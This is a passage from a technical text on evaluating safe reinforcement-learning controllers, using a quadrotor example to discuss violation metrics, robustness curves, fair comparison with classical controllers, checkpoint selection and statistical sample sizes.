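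$$\frac{a\,(\Delta t)^2}{8}.$$

The quadrotor can accelerate sideways at up to 11 m/s², so in still air, checking its position every 20 ms underestimates its peak sideways displacement by at most about half a millimetre. Logging the position twice per second could underestimate the peak by 34 cm. Impact forces change much faster than positions, so a damage model has to run at every physics step, as Balaji and colleagues' model does.

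If the controller learns on the real machine, its violations during learning need their own figure. Tomilin and colleagues measure them with

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt,$$

where $d$ is the budget, $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by half the budget on average over training. On the humanoid speed-limit task, three of the four methods they compared exceeded the budget during training, although all four met it at the end. The method that learned fastest on average, P3O, had the most excess on seven of eight tasks.

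This formula ignores all cost below the budget, so a drone that crashed on every training flight at a cost of 12.5 would score zero. Eckel and colleagues split training into thirds so that safe behavior late in training can't hide dangerous behavior early on. If a policy learns only in simulation, its unsafe behavior during training doesn't affect the people near the real machine. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explicitly assume simulated training in *SB-TRPO* and evaluate only the finished policy.

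### Robustness as a curve

A safety score is measured on one distribution of disturbances. Robustness is how that score changes as the disturbances get stronger, so it is naturally shown as a curve, such as the share of safe flights at each gust strength. The tester can scale the same disturbance traces up and down so that only the strength differs between points.

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) measured such a curve for a two-link pendulum balanced on a cart. They trained each method with 20 seeds, then pushed the upper link with a constant force and recorded the control cost and the share of episodes in which the pendulum fell. With a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes under their controller and in 54% to 100% under the five methods in their main comparison. With a force of 6, outside the training range, it fell in 78% under their controller and 87% to 100% under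 the others. Because the force was constant and didn't respond to the controller, the curve doesn't show the worst case for each size of force.

Part of the narrowing at high force may come from how cost is counted. A fall adds 10 to the cost and ends the episode, so once nearly every episode ends in a fall, the cost can rise little further. The fall rate therefore has to be reported alongside the cost curve.

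Curves for two controllers can cross, so that one has the lower cost without disturbances and the other has the lower cost under strong ones. On a simpler pendulum, one of Lee and Lee's comparison methods had a cost of 0.78 without a push and 53.59 under the strongest push, while another had costs of 8.17 and 34.66. Any average of a method's two costs depends on how often the tester expects each condition.

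### Dividing cost by disturbance energy

Control theory offers a way to summarise robustness in one number. $H_\infty$ control, a classical method for designing controllers against disturbances, considers the ratio of the energy in a system's errors to the energy in the disturbance, and takes the largest value that any disturbance can produce. Lee and Lee use a related ratio:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \lVert w_k \rVert^2\big]}.$$

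The ratio divides the discounted cost by the discounted sum of squared disturbances. It is used in training, where a second policy, the adversary, learns to push the pendulum over. An adversary that maximises cost alone can succeed just by pushing harder, but a harder push raises the ratio only if cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force.

Lee and Lee stress that the ratio holds for one particular adversary and isn't a worst case, so it gives no $H_\infty$ guarantee. They don't use it to score the finished controllers, but dividing their published costs by the squared force approximates the result.

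| Constant force | Cost | Cost divided by squared force | Episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 0.20 | 78% |

This rough version ignores how long each episode lasted. The ratio rises by about 30% while falls go from none to more than three-quarters of episodes. For a linear system with a quadratic cost that starts at rest in its target state, the ratio would be the same at every disturbance strength, so one number would describe it well. That doesn't apply to falling over or hitting a wall, because these are not small linear errors.

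The denominator also doesn't account for how the disturbance varies over time. Slow gusts disturb the quadrotor much more than white noise of the same average energy, so testing with white noise would make a controller look more robust than it is. The ratio is undefined without a disturbance, so it can't describe a controller that drifts into the wall in still air.

A more useful single number for a safety claim is the greatest disturbance strength at which the claim still holds, for example "at most 1% of flights have a violation in average winds up to 9 m/s". An operator can compare this number directly with the weather forecast. It should still come with the curve, because a controller that fails gradually above 9 m/s is safer than one that crashes on every flight at 10 m/s.

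### When conditions change

Violations per change, which the previous section used to make different wind schedules comparable, can be written as

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\ \sum_{t=t_k}^{t_{k+1}-1} c_t,$$

where $t_k$ is the step of the $k$-th change, $M$ is the number of changes, and the last period runs to the end of the test. If the controller also violates the limit in steady wind, the tester should subtract the cost expected over the same time without a change. Otherwise, longer gaps between changes will make every change look worse.

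Recovery time is the time from a change until the drone is back within its limits and stays there for a set period, perhaps two seconds. Without that period, a drone that bounces in and out of the forbidden strip would count as recovered at its first exit. Failed recoveries must stay in the figures. Suppose one controller recovers in 1 second after 80 of 100 changes and crashes after the other 20, while a second always recovers in 3 seconds. The first has the shorter average recovery time if only successful recoveries are counted, but it recovers within 3 seconds after 80% of changes, compared with 100% for the second.

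A controller that keeps learning can also forget how to handle a regime it once mastered. To measure forgetting, the tester saves a copy of the policy at the end of its first spell of strong wind and another just before strong wind returns, then runs both copies, with learning switched off, on the same strong-wind traces:

$$\text{forgetting} = C_{\text{before return}} - C_{\text{end of first spell}}.$$

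If the first copy has a cost of 2 per flight and the second has a cost of 40, forgetting is 38. Coursey and colleagues require a policy to meet the budget in every condition it has learned, which is a pass-or-fail version of this measure. The measure uses saved copies because the live policy starts relearning as soon as the wind returns, so an average over the whole second spell would mix what it forgot with how fast it relearned. A frozen policy without memory can't forget, so its score should be zero.

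### Whether to merge reward and safety

Combining safety and performance into a single score makes the trade-off explicit when choosing a controller. If an inspection flight earns €50 and a collision costs €2,000 in repairs, a 1% collision rate costs €20 per flight on average, which the owner can weigh against the extra earnings from faster inspections. Combining the two can also work in training. Balaji and colleagues subtracted a damage penalty from the reward and raised the share of safe completions from 20% to 100% when a robot moved a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% when it shelved a cereal box.

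Wagner and colleagues object that no amount of some harms is acceptable, and that a positive budget such as 25 confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the training algorithm. They also point out that small penalties tend to produce unsafe policies and large ones overcautious policies. In CRAX, a version of PPO that subtracted cost from reward met the budget on 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest. A better penalty weight might have helped, but the designer would have had to find it for each task.

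Many benchmarks first check which methods stay within the cost limit, then rank only those methods by reward. Ji and colleagues do this in Safety-Gymnasium, as does *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Tomilin and colleagues count a "win" only for the safe method with the highest reward. The safest method they tested met the cost limit in 96% of cases but had 2 wins, while P3O met it in 71% and had 8. With a limit of 25, the rule excludes a method with a cost of 25.1 but not one with a cost of 24.9. It also gives no credit for reducing the cost from 24 to zero.

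Tomilin and colleagues rely less on a single cutoff by training one method with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than loosening it to 35 gained, which the result at 25 alone would not have shown.

A published evaluation should report reward and safety measures separately, although an operator who knows the price of a collision has good reason to merge them when making a decision. Readers can then apply their own weights and see the collision rate, which they couldn't recover from a merged score. Merging also can't restore information that the cost leaves out. Controllers A and B both have an average cost of 10, so if they earned the same reward, they would tie under every possible weight.

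## Comparing learned and classical controllers on equal terms

If a learned policy breaks the 0.5 m limit on 1% of test flights and a classical controller breaks it on 3%, the learned policy may be better, or the gap may exist only because nobody tuned the classical controller for gusts. The second explanation is plausible if the policy's developers trained it on millions of gusty flights but copied the classical controller's gains from a commercial autopilot.

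### What has to be equal

| What has to be equal | An unequal version of the quadrotor test | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The policy trains on the test's score; an engineer adjusts the gains until the flight looks smooth | Learned |
| Tuning effort | 200 combinations of training settings against one set of gains | Learned |
| Training conditions | The policy trains in gusts; the engineer tunes the gains in still air | Learned |
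| Observations | Only the policy receives the wind sensor's reading | Learned |
| Knowledge of the model and disturbance | Only the classical controller receives each simulated drone's exact mass | Classical |
| Computing time per step | The simulator waits 50 ms for a predictive controller that should answer within 20 ms | Classical |
| Safety limit aimed at | One controller aims to stay 0.5 m from the wall, the other 0.8 m | Depends on the measure |

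Yuan and colleagues give the learned and classical controllers the same objective. Many classical controllers minimise a quadratic cost, which is a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands, and the learner's reward is the negative of that cost.

Learned and classical controllers can need very different numbers of tuning trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next settings. Tens of experiments may be enough to tune a structured controller this way, while deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions with its environment. A fairer rule than equal trials is to tune each controller until more tuning stops improving its score, and to publish how much tuning each one received. Trial counts still leave out the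 work of designing the classical controller's structure, which often takes substantial expertise, according to the review.

Computing time is easy to overlook because a simulator normally stops its clock while the controller computes. If a predictive controller needs 50 ms to compute a command on the drone's processor, the tester should hold the old command until the new one would have been ready. With 20 ms steps, the drone then gets a new command every third step, so at 2 m/s it moves 12 cm between commands instead of 4 cm. Yuan and colleagues ran one predictive controller at a reduced rate to save computing time, and they suspect that this made it more vulnerable to noise in its commands.

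### When one controller needs equations

Model predictive control requires equations of motion. A network trained by trial and error in a simulator doesn't use them directly, but it still learns from the simulator's equations. If the test uses the same simulator, the network has already trained with the test's exact mass and motor lag, an advantage that a classical controller designed from a data sheet doesn't have.

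Both teams should therefore receive the same information about the real drone. For the example quadrotor, this could be a mass of 1.0 kg, accurate to 5%. The classical engineers put 1.0 kg into their equations, and the learned policy's makers vary the mass between 0.95 and 1.05 kg in training. The test then draws masses from that range without giving either controller the value.

If nobody knows how wrong the equations are, the tester can run the model-based controller once with the true parameters and once with deliberately wrong ones. Safe-control-gym passes its equations to any controller that can use them, and Yuan and colleagues supplied parameters overestimated by 150% this way. One of their predictive controllers corrects its model from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. On the pole-balancing task, this controller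 closely matched a classical controller that had the true parameters.

In the same experiments, the learned policies needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated data to match how the predictive controller performed before it had collected any. Yuan and colleagues attribute the predictive controller's data efficiency largely to its reasonable starting model, so the result is weak evidence that its learning algorithm is better.

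Equal terms matter less to an operator who only wants to know which controller to install. If the real drone will have a wind sensor that only the learned policy can use, the policy should have it in the test too. But the test then compares two complete systems, and any difference in performance may be due to the sensor.

### How a large gap became a small one

Many researchers believe that learned controllers track paths better than classical ones on quadrotors. Kunapuli and colleagues argue that this belief rests partly on comparisons with three asymmetries:

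- **Objective.** Researchers optimised the learned controller for a stated score but set the classical controller's gains by hand.
- **Task data.** They trained the learned controller on moving paths but tuned the classical one while the drone hovered.
- **Preview.** They showed the learned controller the upcoming path but withheld it from the classical one, which can use it to compute the required acceleration and rotation in advance.

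They checked twelve earlier papers for these asymmetries. Of the seven about learned controllers, three included no comparison with a classical controller of this type. The other four all optimised only the learned controller for an objective. One of the four also gave the learned controller training on moving paths and a full preview, while the classical controller had no such tuning and only a partial preview. None of the five papers about classical controllers included a comparison with a learned controller. The survey is partial, but the direct comparisons it found were few and all unequal in at least one way.

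As in their motor-lag experiment, Kunapuli and colleagues optimised both controllers for the same reward on looping paths. They also gave both the next ten points of the path. The learned controller trained for 200 million steps, about half an hour on a graphics processor, while the classical one had only eight gains to tune. They then removed the equal conditions one at a time on an "aerial manipulator", a quadrotor with a rigid arm. The table shows average rewards, out of a maximum of 15, over 1,000 runs on the looping paths.

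| Version | Learned | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Gains set by hand | not feasible | 13.5 |
| Optimised only for hovering | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| No preview | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| Sum of past errors used instead of preview | not tested | 11.5 |

Preview mattered far more than the other two. The learned controller would have led by 1.7 points if it alone had preview, but it trailed by 0.2 points on equal terms.

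On the plain quadrotor, the learned controller scored 14.2 and the classical one 13.4, about 0.8 and 1.6 points below the maximum. The classical controller earned more reward only on the aerial manipulator, so the paper's conclusion that it wins on reward doesn't hold for both vehicles. A fairer conclusion is that the gap largely closes and that which controller leads depends on the vehicle. The 1,000 runs measure variation between flights, so they don't show how much the learned controller's score would have changed with another training run.

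Averages over a whole run conceal a difference in how the two controllers make errors. The learned controller corrected large starting errors faster, but a small offset remained. The classical controller was slower, but its error shrank to zero. The usual summary, the root-mean-square error, mixes these two effects:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{E}{T} + b^2},$$

where $E$ is the squared error added up while the controller settles, $b$ is the remaining offset and $T$ is the length of the run. Take invented values of $E = 0.05$ m²·s and $b = 3$ cm for a learned controller, and $E = 0.10$ m²·s and $b = 0$ for a classical one. Over 10 seconds the learned controller has the smaller error, 7.7 cm against 10 cm. Over 200 seconds it has the larger one, 3.4 cm against 2.2 cm. The tester can therefore decide the winner by choosing the length of the run.

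For a drone flying beside a wall, correcting quickly after a gust is probably more important than eliminating a steady offset. Its makers can compensate for a steady 3 cm offset by setting the target position 3 cm farther from the wall, but a drone that responds slowly to gusts needs a much larger margin.

Kunapuli and colleagues also tested fast correction directly by having the aerial manipulator catch thrown balls. With 1.09 seconds to reach the ball, the learned controller caught all of them and the classical one caught 37%. With 1.99 seconds, the learned controller caught 99% and the classical one 97%. The learned controller observed the tip of the arm, while the classical one observed only the vehicle's centre of mass, so the researchers trained another learned controller that observed only the centre of mass. It caught 75% in the 1.09-second test. The difference in observations accounts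 for 25 points of the 63-point gap in that test, and the researchers suspect that the classical controller's rigid structure explains the rest.

The learned controller also performed better when mass, inertia and thrust varied from run to run. Without such variation during training or tuning, it averaged 13.3 and the classical controller 12.0. Including the variation raised these averages only to 13.6 and 12.2. But on the pole-balancing task, Yuan and colleagues found that changing the pole length affected model-based controllers less than learned policies. These experiments used different machines and controllers, so a tester shouldn't assume that either type is generally more robust to wrong parameters.

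All of these results come from simulation. Kunapuli and colleagues didn't rerun the experiments in the papers they criticise, so we don't know how much of each reported lead came from the unequal comparison.

### One setting can reorder the learned methods

Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between learned methods. In CRAX's Point Push task, a simulated robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. Three of the safe-learning methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested on this task build on PPO and use its "clip" setting, which limits how much a single update can change the policy and is not specific to safety.

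At the default clip of 0.3, the three methods earned rewards of 25, 31 and 34. A fourth method, FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, earned 50. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clip to 0.1, the three methods earned 81 to 82, with costs still within one unit of the budget of 25. Tuning one of FOCOPS's own settings raised its reward to 71, still below the other three, although those runs lasted 500 million steps instead of 300 million.

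In the main CRAX comparison, which uses a clip of 0.3, FOCOPS has the highest reward of any safe method on this task. The sweep suggests that this lead came largely from a poor clip value for its competitors, more than from how FOCOPS handles the cost constraint. The competitors' general settings follow software tuned for walking robots without safety constraints. Each setting in the sweep had only three training seeds, but an increase from about 30 to 81 in three separate methods is hard to attribute to chance.

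The effect was much smaller on Point Goal, where the same change raised the three methods from about 34 to 37, roughly level with FOCOPS. Because a setting's effect can vary by task, testers should tune every method's general settings on the task at hand. Tuning only the safety-specific settings would have missed most of the improvement on Point Push.

### Which baselines to include

Each baseline should rule out a simpler explanation for a good result. An unconstrained learner, trained only for reward, shows whether the safety limit is hard to meet. On two easy CRAX tasks, unconstrained PPO stayed within the safety budget, so the limit was not hard to meet there.

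Including a learner with a fixed penalty on safety cost shows whether a more complicated safety method is needed. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of first-person game tasks with safety costs, this baseline had the highest reward among the methods within the cost budget on two tasks. The result was very sensitive to the penalty's weight, which the paper varied from 0.1 to 2.0, so a penalty baseline with a single untuned weight is too weak. The tester should also include a standard constrained learner, such as PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the penalty when cost is above the budget and lowers it when cost is below. If this learner does as well as a newly proposed safety method, the new method's special features aren't responsible for its good result.

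A tuned classical controller shows whether the task requires learning. For the quadrotor, it should receive the planned path and have its gains tuned in the same gusts. But a classical controller with fixed gains may lose only because it can't adjust to the wind. The tester can check this with a robust controller, which is designed to tolerate a range of winds, or an adaptive one, which estimates the wind force and compensates for it. The tester also has to check that the added feature helps, because Kunapuli and colleagues' classical controller did slightly worse when it summed past errors instead of previewing the path.

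The last baseline is each controller with the same safety filter, a program that changes a command as little as possible when the command would otherwise lead to a violation. Suppose the learned policy violates the limit on 4% of flights and the classical controller on 2%, but both drop to 0.5% with the filter. If the developers published results only for the learned policy with the filter and the classical controller without it, readers would see 0.5% against 2% and credit learning for a difference caused by the filter.

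However, a shared filter can favor some policies over others. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter can cause jerky motion when the policy doesn't account for the limit and keeps pushing against it. A policy trained together with a filter may avoid this. The tester should therefore report how often the filter intervened, how much of the task each policy completed, and how each policy performed without the filter.

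### Choosing a checkpoint without using the test

Luck can have a large effect when the makers pick the best of a run's checkpoints, or saved policies, on the test flights. Take 20 checkpoints that each violate the limit on 2% of flights, twice what the quadrotor claim allows, and test each on 100 independent flights. The chance that at least one has no violations is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.98^{100}\right)^{20} \approx 94\%.$$

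The makers would then very likely have a checkpoint with a perfect record, even though its policy was no better than before. If all the checkpoints were tested on the same traces, their results would be correlated, which would make it less likely that any of them had a perfect record but wouldn't remove the bias.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated humanoid robots do household tasks, compares reporting the best of about 20 checkpoints from each run with reporting the average of the last five. Choosing the best checkpoint raised the average success rate by 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points, depending on the method. Part of this difference reflected a real decline, because some policies got worse late in training. On a dishwasher-closing task, one method's average success rate peaked at 97% and ended at 27%.

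According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many implementations return the final policy, although nothing guarantees that it is the best one found. This can discard a much better policy. The average score of the last few checkpoints is a fair description of a training method if the developers commit to that measure in advance, but a drone runs only one policy, and the average doesn't show how well that policy performs.

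A deployable policy needs three separate sets of disturbance traces, one for training, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for testing the chosen policy once. Classical controllers need the same division, because an engineer who tries 200 sets of gains on the test flights and reports the best result also benefits from luck.

### Comparing methods at the same achieved cost

Even well-tuned controllers are hard to rank when one earns more reward but also incurs more cost. Rao and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated two-legged robot under adversarial disturbances. Their own method earned a reward of 2,870 at an average cost of 0, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,963 at an average cost of 0.25. Their method is preferable if no violation is acceptable. If a cost of 0.25 is acceptable, we can't tell from these results which method is better, because theirs might also have earned more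 reward if allowed that cost.

CRAX's strict cut-off doesn't handle such cases well either. On the easiest Point Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian won under this rule with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, although Tomilin and colleagues report a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 for FOCOPS.

A reward-against-cost curve avoids both problems. The tester produces several versions of each controller, from cautious to aggressive, and plots each version's reward against its measured cost. To produce these versions, the tester can vary the budget of a constrained learner or the penalty weight of a penalty method, or set a classical controller to fly slower or aim further from the wall. The invented results below use metres of wall inspected per flight as the reward and the share of flights with a violation as the cost.

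| Version | Learned: violations | Learned: metres | Classical: violations | Classical: metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5% | 45 | 0.4% | 48 |
| Middle | 1.5% | 55 | 1.0% | 52 |
| Bold | 4.0% | 62 | 3.0% | 58 |

The learned controller's middle version inspects 3 m more than the classical controller's, but it also violates the limit more often, so the two controllers need to be compared at the same violation rate. At the 1% violation rate the claim allows, a straight line between the learned controller's cautious and middle versions gives 50 m, which is 2 m less than the classical controller. At 3%, the learned controller is ahead, with about 59 m against 58 m. The straight line is a fair estimate because an operator could choose randomly between the two versions before each flight and get exactly those averages.

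The curve must plot the cost a controller achieves, because this can differ greatly from the budget it trained with. Changing the budget for PPO-Lagrangian did trade reward against cost on most CRAX tasks. But in a simulated racing task in *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a similar method trained with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 had a cost between about 41 and 47 every time, with almost the same reward. That experiment used one training seed, but it shows that a budget sweep can produce three nearly identical points. The tester then has to vary something else, such as the penalty weight, or accept that the method has no safe version.

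*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, adds a way to compare methods when nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of violations. It first removes every method that another method beats on both reward and violations. It then scores the remaining methods with different weights on safety and shows where the ranking changes.

The limit can also make methods look equal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried the same cost limit of 20 on six tasks, and on two of them every method's reward fell close to zero. The paper's preferred approach is to set a separate limit for each task. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but the quadrotor's tester can't relax the 1% limit just because every controller performs badly. In that case, the tester can use the reference controller to check whether the task is possible within the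 limit.

### A protocol for the quadrotor

1. Before tuning anything, fix the score and the safety measure. Here they are metres of wall inspected and the share of flights with a violation, with a limit of 1%.
2. Give every team the same data sheet: mass and thrust with their uncertainties, the available sensor readings, the planned path, and the range of winds. If a controller can't use some of the information, publish that fact.
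3. Divide the wind and sensor-fault seeds into tuning, selection and test sets. Keep the test set away from all the teams.
4. Tune every controller for the same score on the tuning set until further tuning stops helping. Include general training settings such as PPO's clip, and publish the number of trials and the computing time.
5. Include an unconstrained learner, a penalty learner, a constrained learner, a tuned classical controller and an adaptive one. Run each with and without the same safety filter.
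6. Prepare at least three versions of each controller, from cautious to bold. Use the selection set to choose checkpoints and gains, and pick the version expected to meet the 1% limit. A version with exactly 1% on the selection set has little room for bad luck, so the team may prefer one with 0.5%.
7. Freeze everything and run all versions once on identical test traces. If a controller takes longer than 20 ms to compute a command, keep applying the old command until the new one is ready.
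8. Publish the whole reward-against-cost curve, and mark the version chosen in step 6. Don't replace it with another version that happened to do better in the test.
9. Repeat the test with any unequal information removed. If the learned policy uses a wind sensor, for example, retrain it without the sensor and report both results.

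## Deciding how many training runs and test episodes are needed

The quadrotor protocol doesn't specify how many flights each controller has to complete or how many times the developers should train each learner. Both numbers depend on what the claim is about. If a policy stays clear of the wall for 3,000 flights, that is good evidence about that policy but very weak evidence about the next policy trained with the same method.

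### What makes the results vary

| Source of variation | Quadrotor example | How to average it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The same method with another seed produces a policy that reacts late to gusts | More training runs |
| Disturbance trace | One flight has a strong gust close to the wall and another has none | More flights with new traces |
| Initial state | One flight starts 1 m from the wall and another 2 m | More flights with new starting points |
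| The simulator itself | The same policy, start and trace produce two different flights | Repeated runs, or a repair to the simulator |

Suppose the developers train $m$ policies and the tester flies each one $n$ times. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the true violation rate from one training run to the next, and $\sigma_{\text{flight}}$ the typical standard deviation between flights of the same policy. The standard error of the method's average violation rate is then

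$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{flight}}^2}{m\,n}} .$$

Flying each policy more times shrinks only the second term. If the training runs differ a lot, the first term soon becomes the larger one, and only more training runs can reduce it.

The quadrotor claim concerns one frozen policy, so the first term doesn't apply, and the tester needs many flights but only one training run. A paper that recommends a training method makes a claim about the method. A manufacturer who plans to retrain the policy for each new drone model also makes a claim about the method, because the policies that will fly don't exist yet.

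### How much a clean record shows

If a policy violates the limit on a share $p$ of flights, the chance that $n$ independent flights are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean flights, or two and a half to five hours of computing at the speeds Yuan and colleagues measured. The quadrotor's 1% limit takes 299 flights. A bound of one in a million would take three million, so probabilities that small require a method other than plain sampling.

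The earlier controller B had one violation in 100 flights, which gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on its true violation rate. The observed rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a true rate more than four times the limit.

A test that allows no violations also rejects many good policies. If the tester runs more flights, the test can allow a few violations and still give 95% confidence that the true violation rate is at most 1%.

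| Violations allowed | Flights needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |

With 299 flights, a policy ten times safer than required still fails the test about one time in four. Simulated flights take few resources, so the last row of the table is usually the better choice. The tester has to choose the row before the first flight.

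The sample size in the rule is the number of independent episodes drawn from the conditions the claim covers. The 3,000 control steps of one flight count as one episode, because a drone that is too close to the wall at one step is probably too close at the next. Replaying 100 traces three times doesn't produce 300 independent flights either. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, the second and third rounds repeat the first.

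### One bad training run in ten

Now suppose the claim is about the method. In an invented example, the developers train ten policies, each with a different seed, and the tester flies each policy 1,000 times. Nine policies have no violations and the tenth has 100.

Pooling the flights gives 100 violations in 10,000, or 1.0%, and the usual formula for a proportion gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. This interval is too narrow because the formula assumes 10,000 independent flights, while all the violations come from one policy. The next training run will probably produce a policy that never fails or one that fails on about a tenth of its flights, rather than one with a violation rate near 1%.

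The key quantity is the share of training runs that go wrong. If one run in ten is bad, the exact 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 0.3% to 45%. If every bad run had the same violation rate as the one observed, the method's average violation rate could be from about 0.03% to 4.5%.

The violation rates of the ten policies have a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is about 1.0 point, ten times the 0.1 point calculated by pooling all the flights. Cutting the test from 1,000 to 100 flights per policy would raise the standard error only to about 1.04 points. Someone with a fixed computing budget should therefore train more policies and test each one less, as long as each gets enough flights to detect a bad policy.

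After ten clean training runs, the exact form of the rule for clean records gives a 95% upper confidence bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$ on the share of runs that go wrong. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 clean runs.

An easier option for an operator is to discard the tenth policy and fly one of the others. If someone tests every policy before it flies, a single bad seed wastes a training run but isn't a danger. This protection is lost when a controller keeps learning on the real drone, because each drone carries out its own learning run and nobody can discard a bad one beforehand.

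### How many seeds researchers use

Researchers have worried about small numbers of seeds for years, and they still cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) on the subject. Tomilin and colleagues have now used the CRAX benchmark to measure the problem in current safe-learning methods. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks, then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. They express its half-width as a percentage of the average score, combining results for reward and cost.

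The last column of the table is a separate calculation of the chance of seeing no bad runs if one training run in ten goes wrong.

| Training seeds | Half-width of the interval in CRAX | Chance of missing a fault that affects one run in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% of the average | 81% |
| 3 | About 40% | 73% |
| 5 | About 22% | 59% |
| 10 | About 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest | 35% |
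| 20 | Still about 30% on the hardest | 12% |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, although they use ten themselves. This is reasonable advice for estimating an average score but too optimistic for safety, because five runs would more often than not miss a fault that affects one run in ten. A 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once requires 29 runs.

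An interval can also be narrow by chance. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to score similarly. A reader who saw only the three-seed result could not have known this. The intervals stayed wide on the hardest tasks because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful, as the tenth policy in the example did.

The lane-keeping test by Yun and colleagues has the same design as the invented example, with ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed, and reports two safety figures. One is the share of all 10,000 episodes that were safe, which was 64.2% for constrained policy optimization. The other summarises the ten policies separately. If the episodes were independent, the margin of error on the 64.2% would be less than one percentage point. But the interval for the typical policy runs from 32.5% to 99.6%, so a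 new training run could produce anything from a mostly unsafe policy to a nearly perfect one. Another method, MPS, was safe in 97.8% of episodes, with an interval of 97.5% to 98.2%. It failed at almost the same rate with every seed, so pooling its episodes does little harm.

Their per-policy figure is an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps one extreme result from distorting a comparison of typical performance, but in a safety test that result may be the most important one. In the invented example, the interquartile mean of the violation rate is exactly zero because it drops the tenth policy. The pooled rate of 1.0% does show that violations occurred, so it is good to report both figures and better to report all ten rates.

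The 1,000 episodes also have to vary the conditions that the claim covers. Yun and colleagues define a problem with deterministic dynamics and a random starting state, so their episodes appear to sample starting positions but no gusts. That suits their purpose because their method comes with a proof for known dynamics. A quadrotor test with 1,000 starting points and a fixed wind would leave the main part of the claim untested.

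### Replaying the same traces for every controller

If two controllers fly through different winds, part of the difference in their results comes from the winds. Replaying the same traces for both removes most of that part. For results $A$ and $B$ on the same flight, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

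The covariance is usually positive when the two controllers share traces, because a gust that makes one fail often makes the other fail too. It is zero when they are tested on separate traces.

Suppose controller A violates the limit on 30 of 1,000 flights and controller B on 20. If the controllers are tested on separate disturbance traces, their per-flight variances add up to $0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0487$, and the standard error of the difference in violation rates is 0.70 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's rate minus B's runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so we can't tell from this test which controller is safer.

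Now let the traces be shared, and let the results fall as follows.

| | B violates | B is clean |
|---|---|---|
| A violates | 18 | 12 |
| A is clean | 2 | 968 |

Both controllers fail on 18 traces and neither fails on 968, so only the other 14 contribute to the difference, and the variance drops to $0.014 - 0.01^2 = 0.0139$. The standard error is now 0.37 points and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points, so B is very probably safer under these winds. With separate traces, each controller would have needed about 3,500 flights for the same precision.

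Pairing helps only when the disturbance trace causes the failures. If each controller fails at random moments unrelated to the wind, the covariance is near zero and pairing doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. Pairing also stops working when the disturbance reacts to the controller. Two cars can start in identical traffic, but once one brakes earlier, the drivers around it behave differently and the two episodes diverge.

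Comparing training methods requires many training runs, even when every policy is tested on the same disturbance traces. Replaying 1,000 wind traces for one policy from each method shows which of those two policies is safer, but the result could change if both methods were retrained with different seeds.

### When the same settings give different results

Pairing and replay both depend on the simulator producing the same result when a run is repeated. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes two driving setups in which the simulator did not do this. The paper compares PPO-Lagrangian with a version that receives a small bonus when CLIP, a model that matches images to text, rates the scene as similar to descriptions of safe driving.

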